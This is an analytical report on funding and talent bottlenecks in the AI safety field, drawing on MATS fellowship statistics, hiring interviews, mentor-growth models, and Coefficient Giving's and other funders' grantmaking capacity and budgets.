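The largest experiment in giving a research field more money is probably the doubling of the NIH's budget, which the Clinton administration began and the Bush administration completed in 2003. Universities expanded their medical centers and hired many young researchers, often on salaries that depended on winning further grants. The money did increase the number of researchers, as the economist's objection predicts.

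*Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the doubling produced no dramatic increase in high-quality work and made some existing problems worse, particularly for younger researchers. Once the budget stopped growing, more scientists competed for grants and a smaller proportion succeeded.

A simplified example shows how a bigger budget can make grants harder to get. Suppose an agency has 400 grants running, each lasting four years, and 100 of them end each year. It receives 400 applications a year and approves 100, or 25%. Then its budget doubles, so it can make 500 new grants that year. If the money attracts twice as many applicants, 62.5% of them succeed. The following year only 100 grants end, so the agency can make just 100 new ones. It still has 800 applicants, and the success rate falls to 12.5%, half of what it was before the budget doubled.

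The NIH's budget grew over several years, so the real change was less abrupt. It is also hard to say how much good research the extra money produced, because there was no comparable agency whose budget stayed the same. Still, the episode shows how a field can go from having too few people to having too little money because a funder succeeded in attracting people. The same could happen in AI safety if donations linked to Anthropic's share price paid for a large expansion and then fell.

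### How the diagnosis for AI safety has changed

AI safety has already been through one such cycle, on a much smaller scale. According to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, for several years before 2023 grantmakers usually said they could fund every project and person they found promising and have money left over, but it was hard to turn that extra money into new researchers.

Large donations from the owners of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, then sped up the field's growth. One reader of the post recalled that FTX had a low bar for grants, so it started many projects and encouraged even more people to join. When the company collapsed in late 2022, some recipients never got the money they had been promised, and others were afraid to spend what they had received in case a court took it back. The people FTX had attracted stayed in the field and applied to the remaining funders.

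By mid-2023, the post reported, the situation had reversed. One new grant program had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, didn't have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make. The post concluded that people who had held back donations because money was not the problem should now give, and that grants to train beginners had become less attractive to funders. Its author was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on conversations, but a representative of the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed in the comments that the fund could use more money.

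Even then, money was not scarce everywhere. A reader compared two funders' AI safety grants from 2022. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent over $70 million on 53 grants, an average of about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $5 million on 135 grants, an average of $38,000. The reader concluded that individuals and small projects were short of money, while established organizations had less trouble. An organization might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, because the applications took similar amounts of work and the organization was better known.

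The two funders' budgets were also connected. Readers estimated that Open Philanthropy provided between about 40% and two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. If Open Philanthropy had plenty of money, it could have ended the smaller fund's shortage by giving it more. When one reader asked Open Philanthropy staff what limited their spending, they said they had too few qualified grantmakers. Another reader pointed out that after FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants because there was less money overall, which is what a funder does when money is the limit.

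A staff member at FAR, an alignment research organization, wrote that it could "definitely use more funding" but would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it. The two options had become much closer in value, and someone with high earning potential and little aptitude for the research might now do more good by donating.

This kind of comparison is the most direct test of a talent constraint, and researchers can quantify it by asking managers how large a donation would make up for losing a recent hire. The answers need careful interpretation because managers may be thinking of their best recruit instead of a typical one, and of someone they have already spent months training. A manager with a large reserve will also name a higher sum than one struggling to meet payroll, even if the two recruits are equally good.

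Coefficient Giving expected to make $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, about 14 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022, although the newer figure may include a wider range of work. To keep the 2022 balance between money and talent at the same cost per person, the field would have needed about 14 times as many suitable people. The field has grown, but nothing suggests that it has grown that much.

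Muehlhauser's 2026 complaint that AI safety is "extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers" fits this change, and it repeats what Open Philanthropy staff were saying in 2023, when the smaller funds were running out of money. The shortage of people who could find and judge good projects apparently lasted through both periods, while the shortage of money for individual researchers depended on which donors were giving that year.

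## Researchers and the mentors who train them

Donors have already paid for a large expansion of AI safety training. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year, according to an estimate from spring 2026. That is more than the 1,400 full-time workers one reader counted in the whole field, although that count was probably too low and one person can finish two fellowships in a year. Employers still have trouble finding researchers they want to hire, because most fellows are beginners when they finish and employers mainly want people who need little supervision.

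### From a course to a first job

A newcomer, such as a software engineer who wants to change fields, often starts with a course. BlueDot offers a free 30-hour course on AI safety. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations how newcomers should prepare, and the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses more often than any other program (*Survey results*, 2025).

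The engineer then needs practice in research and applies for a fellowship. Applications for the winter 2027 program at MATS, which runs from January 19 to April 10, closed on September 6, 2026. Applicants wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who reached the later rounds could also face a three-to-five-hour coding test and interviews with mentors.

MATS pays each winter fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows also get up to $8,000 a month for computing, or $16,000 if their research is technical. They work full-time on a project and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, which describes an earlier cohort. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks their progress and helps when they get stuck. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS has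 recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

The engineer spends roughly 14 to 20 months getting from the application deadline to the end of an extension. Donors can pay for almost all of this time but can shorten it very little. In a first job, a donor can pay the engineer's salary, but the employer still has to find an experienced colleague with time to supervise.

### Choosing the fellows

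Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many admit fewer people than they have room for. Both claims accompanied the spring estimate of fellowship graduates and come from research its author had not yet published, so outsiders could not check them. The low acceptance rates also exaggerate how hard it is to enter the field, because people apply to several programs. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programs would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent.

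The empty places matter more to a donor, because a program that can't fill them gains little from money to add more. It might gain more from a better way to find or recognize good applicants.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. A language model did much of the early sorting, removing clearly unsuitable applicants and scoring the rest, which left 804 people for mentors to consider. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take, and 63 of those went on the waiting list.

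MATS had weak evidence at each stage. In an unsigned and apparently internal analysis, MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so these comparisons probably understate how well the process separates strong applicants from very weak ones. But chance must decide many cases near the cutoff, and some people on the waiting list were probably as good as some who got places.

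### What the MATS record shows

MATS has grown quickly since 2019, when it received its first grant, $250,000 from Coefficient Giving. It was then a side project started by some students linked to Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24. By 2025 a typical cohort had about 100 fellows, and in summer 2026 there were 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also began running three cohorts a year instead of two.

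Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in a fundraising appeal for the 2026 programs that each additional fellow costs $40,800. He did not itemize the figure, but the summer cohort's $15,000 stipend and $12,000 computing budget would account for about two thirds of it. Under the more generous winter 2027 package, a technical fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $67,000 before housing and meals.

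Even so, fellowships cost little compared with the money available. At Kidd's figure, a thousand more fellows would cost $41 million, about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI in 2026. Places for all 63 people on the summer waiting list would have cost about $2.6 million, if mentors had had time for them.

Kidd also reported that 80% of people who finished MATS before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded organizations or teams in the field. According to the newest figure on the MATS website, 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The second group includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the lower percentage doesn't show that the share has fallen.

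Neither figure shows how many people work in the field because of MATS. The program picks people who already want to do this work and are good enough to beat about 17 other applicants, so many might have entered the field without it. Suppose each extra fellow costs $40,800 and 75% of fellows end up in the field. If 10% of all fellows would have done so anyway, MATS spends $63,000 for each person it adds to the field. If 50% would have, the cost is $163,000, and if 70% would have, it is over $800,000. These shares are invented, but the calculation shows that the cost depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, which an alumni count can't show.

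In 2025 MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. Of 123 people who replied, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The answers came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. These benefits are worth different amounts to the field. Better skills make a person more productive, but a stronger résumé may only help them win a job that someone equally good would otherwise have had. A stronger résumé does more good if it keeps an employer from overlooking a capable person.

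It is also hard to say which jobs should count. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni classed their work as AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), including two who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. People disagree about whether such jobs make AI safer. A count at one date also doesn't show who will stay. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which gathers records of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, lists retention after one, two and three years as an open question.

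MATS could get closer to an answer by following the people on its waiting list. If they entered the field at a much lower rate than the people who narrowly got places, the difference would probably be due to the program.

For a donor funding more places, the next fellow also matters more than the average one. Over four cohorts before summer 2026, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, so there is no obvious sign that MATS has lowered its standards as it has grown. But mentors may rate fellows against others in the same cohort, which would hide a gradual decline.

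Other programs grow more cheaply by offering participants less. SPAR, a remote program that allows part-time work and pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum commenter who appears to be from MATS bets that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact. This is a competitor's guess, and even if it is right, the cheaper places could still be worth funding.

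### A calculation of the mentor limit

The number of MATS mentors grew fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, while the number of fellows roughly doubled, so the ratio of fellows to mentors fell from about three to 1.2. MATS evidently had no trouble attracting mentors, although some fellows have more than one mentor.

Mentoring a fellow for an hour or two a week over three months is a modest commitment for a senior researcher, but a new employee may need several hours a week for a year or more. If all of this year's roughly 2,250 fellowship graduates took jobs in the field and each supervisor could train two of them, the field would need about 1,125 supervisors. That is most of the estimated workforce of 1,400, which includes beginners and office staff, and another class would arrive the next year.

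Supervisors come mainly from earlier beginners, so their number can grow only after a delay. Let M be the number of mentors in a given year and f the number of newcomers each one trains that year. Suppose a share s of those newcomers become mentors after T years, and no mentors leave. Then

M(this year) = M(last year) + s × f × M(T years ago).

The table starts with 100 mentors who each train two newcomers a year. One newcomer in five becomes a mentor after four years. All these numbers are invented.

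| Change from the starting case | Mentors after 2 years | Mentors after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 180 |
| Each mentor trains four newcomers instead of two | 100 | 260 |
| Newcomers become mentors after two years instead of four | 140 | 308 |
| The field also recruits 20 mentors a year from other fields | 140 | 288 |

In the first two rows, the number of mentors stays the same for more than three years, however much donors spend on fellowships. Spending helps sooner if it brings in experienced people. They may be expensive, since Myers found that biomedical scientists needed large grants to change direction, but a few dozen could do more for the field's growth than several hundred additional fellows. Kidd's appeal included plans for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. A donor who cares about results within five years would have good reason to consider that plan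 before funding another large class of beginners.

### Whom organizations hire

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that many talented juniors were entering the field but organizations lacked the senior people to train them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. Organizations therefore choose people who can set their own research direction and contribute almost immediately.

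The same shortage makes hiring mistakes more damaging. Managers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone whose judgment they know. They give little weight to general academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A fellowship helps partly by letting a mentor watch someone work for three months. Some managers found even that too short to tell whether a fellow was independent or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials that would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people.

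Teichman's report summarizes impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also raises money on the argument that the field needs more trained people. But the conclusion that juniors are hard to absorb is more believable because it is awkward for a program that mostly trains juniors. Some interviewees also said that internal rules on staff numbers prevented hiring at a few larger organizations, even though supervisors were available.

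BlueDot heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty is finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. Few candidates have five years' experience in AI safety, so employers also look for strong records in other fields. BlueDot recommends its own course to such people as an introduction to the subject. It also points out that most of these organizations have fewer than 50 people and can't match the salaries at large technology companies. Part of the shortage may therefore be due to the salaries on offer.

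The requirements are lower for some jobs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several answers to the 80,000 Hours survey suggested one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough outside technical research. The leaders had particular trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

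Experienced people from other fields describe a different problem, which is getting hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organizations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and many had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. One organization received 670 applications for a single position, and a hiring manager elsewhere usually saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Posts still stayed open for months, and some employers apparently preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire.

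Most of the people interviewed had responded to an earlier article on hiring problems, so the interviews probably overrepresent frustrated applicants. Some candidates with impressive résumés also did poorly in work trials. Still, the accounts suggest that organizations overlook some of the experienced people they say they need. If so, better hiring methods might add senior staff faster and for much less money than training.

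### Managers, operations staff and founders

Research managers can let senior researchers train more people in the same time. At MATS, they help fellows plan projects, solve practical problems and coordinate with mentors. If this help lets each mentor take three newcomers instead of two, the field's training capacity grows as much as it would with 50% more mentors.

These managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a "substantial bottleneck", partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being outstanding researchers. In a small set of interviews from 2026, employers disagreed about how much managers need to know beforehand. One argued that a manager without a research background would struggle, while another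 thought a capable senior person could learn the context in weeks.

Senior operations staff run finance, recruitment, legal work and internal planning. Without a good head of operations, a research group may be unable to manage more researchers even if it can afford them. Organizations can often hire accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety, but running a training program requires more knowledge of the field. Candidates to run these programs tend to be either junior people who know AI safety or experienced managers who don't. The shortage is uneven. One small, established research organization had just hired someone through a referral and no longer considered operations a major concern.

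Most training programs have selected for research ability, so people with other skills have had fewer ways to enter the field. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders, who help the field grow by doing work such as running training programs and matching people with jobs. This may help, but someone fresh from a fellowship will not have the ten years of management experience that growing organizations often want.

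The evidence for a shortage of founders is mostly anecdotal. Several organizations have struggled to find leaders, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists founders as a bottleneck, though Muehlhauser thinks funders can ease it by searching for them. A review of hiring evidence in spring 2026 found no solid data on whether too few people want to start organizations, and no incubator reporting a lack of promising founders. There may be enough promising founders but too little support for them. Founders also take more risk than researchers, often for little extra pay or status, so higher pay or several years of promised funding might attract more of them.

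### Whether AI agents can replace junior researchers

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing a program. If they could do the work of junior researchers, donors could buy research by paying for computing, and the field would need fewer mentors. MATS raised its computing budget per fellow from about $4,000 a month in summer 2026 ($12,000 for 12 weeks) to $8,000 a month in the autumn and up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows in winter 2027. These increases show that MATS thinks computing is worth much more money than before, but not how much extra research it buys. MATS also gives each budget to a fellow, so it is still using computing to help people do research, not to replace them.

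Teichman's interviewees expected agents to replace some junior work. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were starting to let agents build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good questions and judge an agent's results. These forecasts date from late 2025, and agents have improved since.

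Agents also make it easier for people without much engineering experience to run experiments, as Kidd discussed in the 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Employers have mostly wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", researchers who develop an existing idea through many experiments. Demand is starting to shift as coding agents take over some of the engineering. A newcomer's first project may therefore be easier to do but less likely to lead to a job.

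How far money can replace people depends on how long it takes to check an AI agent's work. Suppose a senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision and a junior's project takes four, so the researcher can supervise two juniors. If an agent's project takes two hours to check, the researcher can run four and get twice as much done, assuming the results are equally good. If errors are so hard to find that checking takes eight hours, the researcher can run only one, and cheap computing does not help much. Better agents may need less checking, but in safety research a plausible wrong answer can be worse than no answer.

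Replacing juniors would also reduce the supply of mentors. If half as many newcomers got the jobs in which they learn to judge research, the example with 100 mentors would have 140 after five years instead of 180. That would not matter if agents learned to choose questions and judge results as well as senior researchers do. Until then, a donor who pays only for computing may get more research this year but leave the field with fewer experienced people later. One way to avoid this would be to fund some junior posts even where an agent would be cheaper.

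## Grantmakers as the limit on AI safety spending

Someone has to find an AI safety project and decide that it deserves a grant before a donor's money can pay for it. Staff at Coefficient Giving and several other funders think a shortage of people to do this now limits AI safety spending more than a shortage of money does.

### What a grantmaker does

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, describes the grantmaker's job. 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving, where the guide's author used to work. The grantmaker first asks whether the project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants could run it. Applicants may oversell their plans, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and outside experts. AI safety grantmakers seldom estimate cost-effectiveness as GiveWell does. They rely mostly on rules of thumb, conversations with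 colleagues and the results of similar grants, and reserve calculations for smaller questions, such as a bill's chance of passing Congress. The grantmaker then decides whether to set conditions and writes up the case for whoever approves the grant.

A renewal can be much quicker, because the grantmaker already knows the organization. Active grantmaking usually takes much longer, because the grantmaker has to study an area, work out what is missing, outline a project, find a founder and often help recruit staff and a board. One grantmaker flew to another country to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organization.

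A grantmaker can also develop a small application into a more ambitious project instead of just approving or rejecting it. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) recalls that Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a more ambitious project in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Gross and Agrawal founded a company, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

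The table uses invented numbers to show how the type of grant affects how much money one grantmaker can grant in a 44-week working year. The time for a new application includes time spent on applications the grantmaker rejects.

| Type of grant | Staff time per grant | Size of grant | Money moved in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 2 weeks | $5 million | $110 million |
| New application | 2 weeks | $1 million | $22 million |
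| New organization with a recruited founder | 12 weeks | $3 million | $11 million |

If a funder has more money than its staff can grant, it should compare grants by how much good they do per week of staff time. With these numbers, a dollar for a new organization would have to do twice as much good as a dollar for an approved application to justify the extra work, and ten times as much as a dollar for a renewal. But renewals can't absorb the whole budget, because existing grantees eventually run out of good uses for more money.

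Coefficient Giving faced this choice in early 2026 with its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had invited individuals and organizations worldwide to suggest projects by January 25. The funder later closed the program so that its staff could do more active grantmaking, although Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have enough people for both.

### How many grantmakers there are

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 counting program leaders and advisers. Hazell worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years before he joined the Astralis Foundation, a newer AI safety funder. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

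The number may now be higher. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a charitable funding platform, counts 43 people who work on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI teams alone. Other funders have far fewer. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, but the foundation has publicly named only three people working on AI safety grants. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

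Muehlhauser forecast that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and he thinks more than $100 million is plausible. In a notice for the same round of hiring, Coefficient Giving gave a lower average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker, which includes staff who work on biosecurity. It added that many grantmakers move over $50 million in their first year.

Muehlhauser writes that if Coefficient Giving makes one fewer hire, the money that person would have granted usually stays in an account for another year. Much of a new grantmaker's contribution is therefore to make grants sooner. That matters little if the same grants would do as much good next year, but a lot if very powerful AI systems arrive within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks they may.

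Hazell and Muehlhauser both wrote to encourage people to become grantmakers, and Muehlhauser was advertising jobs at his own organization, Coefficient Giving. He said it had extended its deadline because it had too few applications. A reader later posted a rejection letter that gave the number of applications as more than 1,500. Both statements can be true if few applicants were suitable, but they annoyed people who had applied. In mid-October, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles and took only general expressions of interest.

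Low pay is probably not the main obstacle. Coefficient Giving's 2025 job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, listed salaries of about $212,000 to $287,000 for the most senior recruits. Even the top of that range is less than 1% of the money moved by someone who grants $30 million a year, so the funder could afford to double it. But Mendel explains that his team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them don't want to leave research. When he received his own offer, he was the only candidate left.

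### From $40 million to $140 million

The best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. The team granted $40 million in 2024 and expected to grant more than $140 million in 2025. Over about the same period it tripled in size, apparently from one grant investigator to three. Mendel writes that the team judged both its best and its marginal grants to do about as much good per dollar as before. If he is right, the team had been missing many grants as good as the ones it made.

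Mendel doesn't explain how the team judged impact, and he gives no data. The claim is the team's opinion of its own grants, in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs there. He also made it before the end of 2025, when many of that year's projects had probably produced few results, so the team could compare most of the grants only by how promising they looked.

The extra staff may not have caused all of the growth, because a funder that decides to spend more will probably hire people and make larger grants at the same time. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI models under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If that grant came from the technical team's budget, it made up about a quarter of the team's total for the year, and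 it probably took far less work than making $36 million in small grants.

Some details do support Mendel's account. According to the job notice, the team had to triage proposals "aggressively" because it had too few people to investigate all the promising ones. Hazell recalls that good proposals at Coefficient Giving sometimes waited too long or were rejected for the same reason. The funder could test these impressions by asking outside experts to score a random sample of the proposals it set aside, mixed in with ones it funded. If the two groups scored about equally well, the case for more grantmakers would be much stronger.

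### Why known organizations still have funding gaps

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants part-time, doubted that Coefficient Giving needed more staff to spend its money. In a reply to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR, MATS, Apollo, Palisade and Tarbell. Apollo tests AI models for deception, Palisade demonstrates dangerous AI abilities, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

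Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses temporary evaluators. They spend a month or two looking into applicants and direct millions of dollars to groups like these, based on a common-sense judgment that the groups seem good and need money. Alexander argued that if this method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it, and if it does harm, SFF should stop using it.

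Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving admires might still need money, though he didn't discuss particular organizations. The reasons call for different solutions.

| Muehlhauser's reason | What would close the gap |
|---|---|
| The group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving | Other donors |
| More spending would do some good, but too little to meet Coefficient Giving's bar | A lower bar, or another donor who has one |
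| The group found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months | More grantmakers, or quicker checks |
| The group is waiting for Coefficient Giving to investigate it | More grantmakers, or quicker checks |

Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was, so his reply does not show how many of the gaps more grantmakers would close. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, mostly within the past year. Even if each of the five could use $10 million, the total would be only 5% of the $1 billion the funder expected to spend in 2026.

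Muehlhauser was more cautious about SFF's method. He said Coefficient Giving was happy to support many of SFF's grantees, but that he knew unfavorable information about some others. He also expected his own team to spend most of its new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF almost always responds to applications.

This partly answers Alexander's question. Coefficient Giving could move money faster with its existing staff, but it thinks they can do more good by creating new organizations. So the case for hiring depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works. One reader doubted that it does, because recruiting people into a new field is hard and Coefficient Giving had not published much evidence of success. Another, who had helped start new projects, thought founding one organization was usually better than persuading other people to found two, because a vision is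 hard to pass on and the best potential founders are often busy with something equally good.

The evidence for active grantmaking consists mainly of individual successes. For example, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, also run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant from Coefficient Giving persuaded it to go ahead. Examples like this show that active grantmaking can work, but not how often. Successes are easier to find than failures because an unsuccessful search for a founder leaves no organization to write about.

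### One grantmaker for every 28 workers

The reader who had estimated the field at 1,400 full-time workers divided that by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker, which seemed too few to keep a grantmaker busy. If a typical organization has ten staff, 28 workers make up about three organizations. Many people in the field work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field was the wrong number to use, because grantmakers also have to find people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them. The first reader was not persuaded, and argued that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter at some point, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should clearly switch to doing the work themselves. The reader added that if money is plentiful but good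 projects are scarce, perhaps experienced grantmakers should run projects.

The budget explains why the two sides disagree. If 50 grantmakers share $1 billion, each has $20 million to place. At $250,000 per worker for salary and other costs, that would pay for 80 people, nearly three times the 28 the reader counted. The grantmakers therefore have to find new people or fund much more computing. That gives them enough work, but it also means the field is short of people to fund. A new grantmaker who can't bring more capable people into the field may mostly compete with colleagues for the same grantees.

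### Faster review and part-time evaluators

Several readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't review grants less thoroughly or hire people slightly below its usual standard. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is also scarce, and employees who need a lot of supervision take up much of it. A reader replied that the funder should then hire more managers. Mendel worried about the long-term effects of greatly lowering the hiring standard, but conceded that his team might have struck the wrong balance.

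According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

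The funder is also making larger grants. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. It is also giving Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three years, more than double what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. The grants to Redwood and Epoch are close to what Alexander recommended, since both organizations were already well known.

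In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and training, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its AI staff can't have grown close to twelvefold, so most of the increase must have come from larger grants and faster decisions. The shortage of grantmakers evidently limited spending less than it had seemed to in the spring. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. It will take longer to learn whether the faster grants are as good as the slower ones.

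Funders can also save staff time by delegating decisions. In September, Coefficient Giving moved its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot. Coefficient Giving also started Project Tailwind, an open call for founders seeking from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The call should attract some founders whom grantmakers would otherwise have to find one by one.

Part-time evaluators can help as well. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, funds SFF, and Moskovitz joined him as a donor in 2026. In this year's main round, twelve part-time evaluators recommended about $63 million for 115 grants, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that. SFF also lets about 40 people approve smaller grants on their own, with budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. Moskovitz also donates to Lightcone Commons, a similar system that expects to grant $45 million in its first round. It charges donors an extra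 2% to pay its 15 part-time evaluators, who include Alexander.

Applications for this year's SFF round closed in April, and SFF published its recommendations at the end of September. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. A few days later, SFF withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Part-time evaluators can judge a lot of proposals, but full-time staff still have to run the process, check recipients and deal with disputes. One of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that legal and administrative costs depend mainly on the number of grants, not their size. A system that makes many small grants therefore spends a larger share of its money on overhead.

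### Dollars per evaluator

Both fields need people to judge grants, but AI safety seems to have fewer of them per dollar, though this depends on who is counted. If 30 to 60 people grant $1 billion for AI safety, each handles $17 million to $33 million. GiveWell (2026) projects about $1 billion, which comes to about $13 million for each of the 79 researchers it had in July.

| Group | Expected grants in 2026 | People counted | Amount per person |
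|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Hazell's estimate | $1 billion | 30–60 grantmakers | $17–33 million |
| Coefficient Giving's AI teams | $1 billion | 43 people who work on grants | $23 million |
| AI safety funders listed by Manifund | About $1.85 billion | About 140 staff | $13 million |
| GiveWell | $1 billion | 79 researchers | $13 million |

The first row divides one funder's budget by the number of grantmakers worldwide. If the whole field grants $1.85 billion, the same 30 to 60 people handle $31 million to $62 million each. Manifund's staff numbers include many people in operations and communications, who don't evaluate grants. Its figures are often guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another.

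GiveWell's researchers and AI safety grantmakers also do different jobs. *How We're Scaling Our Impact* (2026) explains that GiveWell's researchers study past grants and commission new evidence as well as choosing grants. GiveWell says they spent tens of thousands of hours on more than 200 formal investigations in 2025. An AI safety grantmaker builds fewer detailed models but may spend months looking for a founder. Grant size matters too, because a funder that gives $160 million to one organization can handle far more money per staff member than one that makes 160 grants of $1 million.

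A high figure therefore doesn't prove a shortage of grantmakers. A funder with two employees could give two large institutions $500 million each and not need a third employee. Whether there is a shortage depends on how much good the funder misses because nobody has time to look for it, which neither field has measured.

### Dependence on one funder

Most estimates say that Coefficient Giving provides more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety. In Manifund's list, Coefficient Giving provides about 54% of the money expected in 2026. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many organizations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million that year across all its causes, more than double the amount in 2024. Tuna and Moskovitz are still its main source of money.

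When one funder is so large, its legal limits and preferences affect the whole field. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law prohibits it from supporting political candidates and tightly restricts its spending on lobbying. Groups that lobby for AI laws therefore rely more on individuals, who can give to them freely but usually can't deduct the gift. A lobbying group can be funding-constrained while a research group with the same goals is talent-constrained.

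Good Ventures has also chosen not to fund some kinds of work. Todd's list of these in early 2025 included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be conscious, and groups connected with the rationalist community, an online movement that was an early source of concern about AI. Some think tanks outside the United States may also avoid Good Ventures' money because they don't want to seem to be under American influence. Good Ventures may have sound reasons for its choices, but few other donors can replace its funding.

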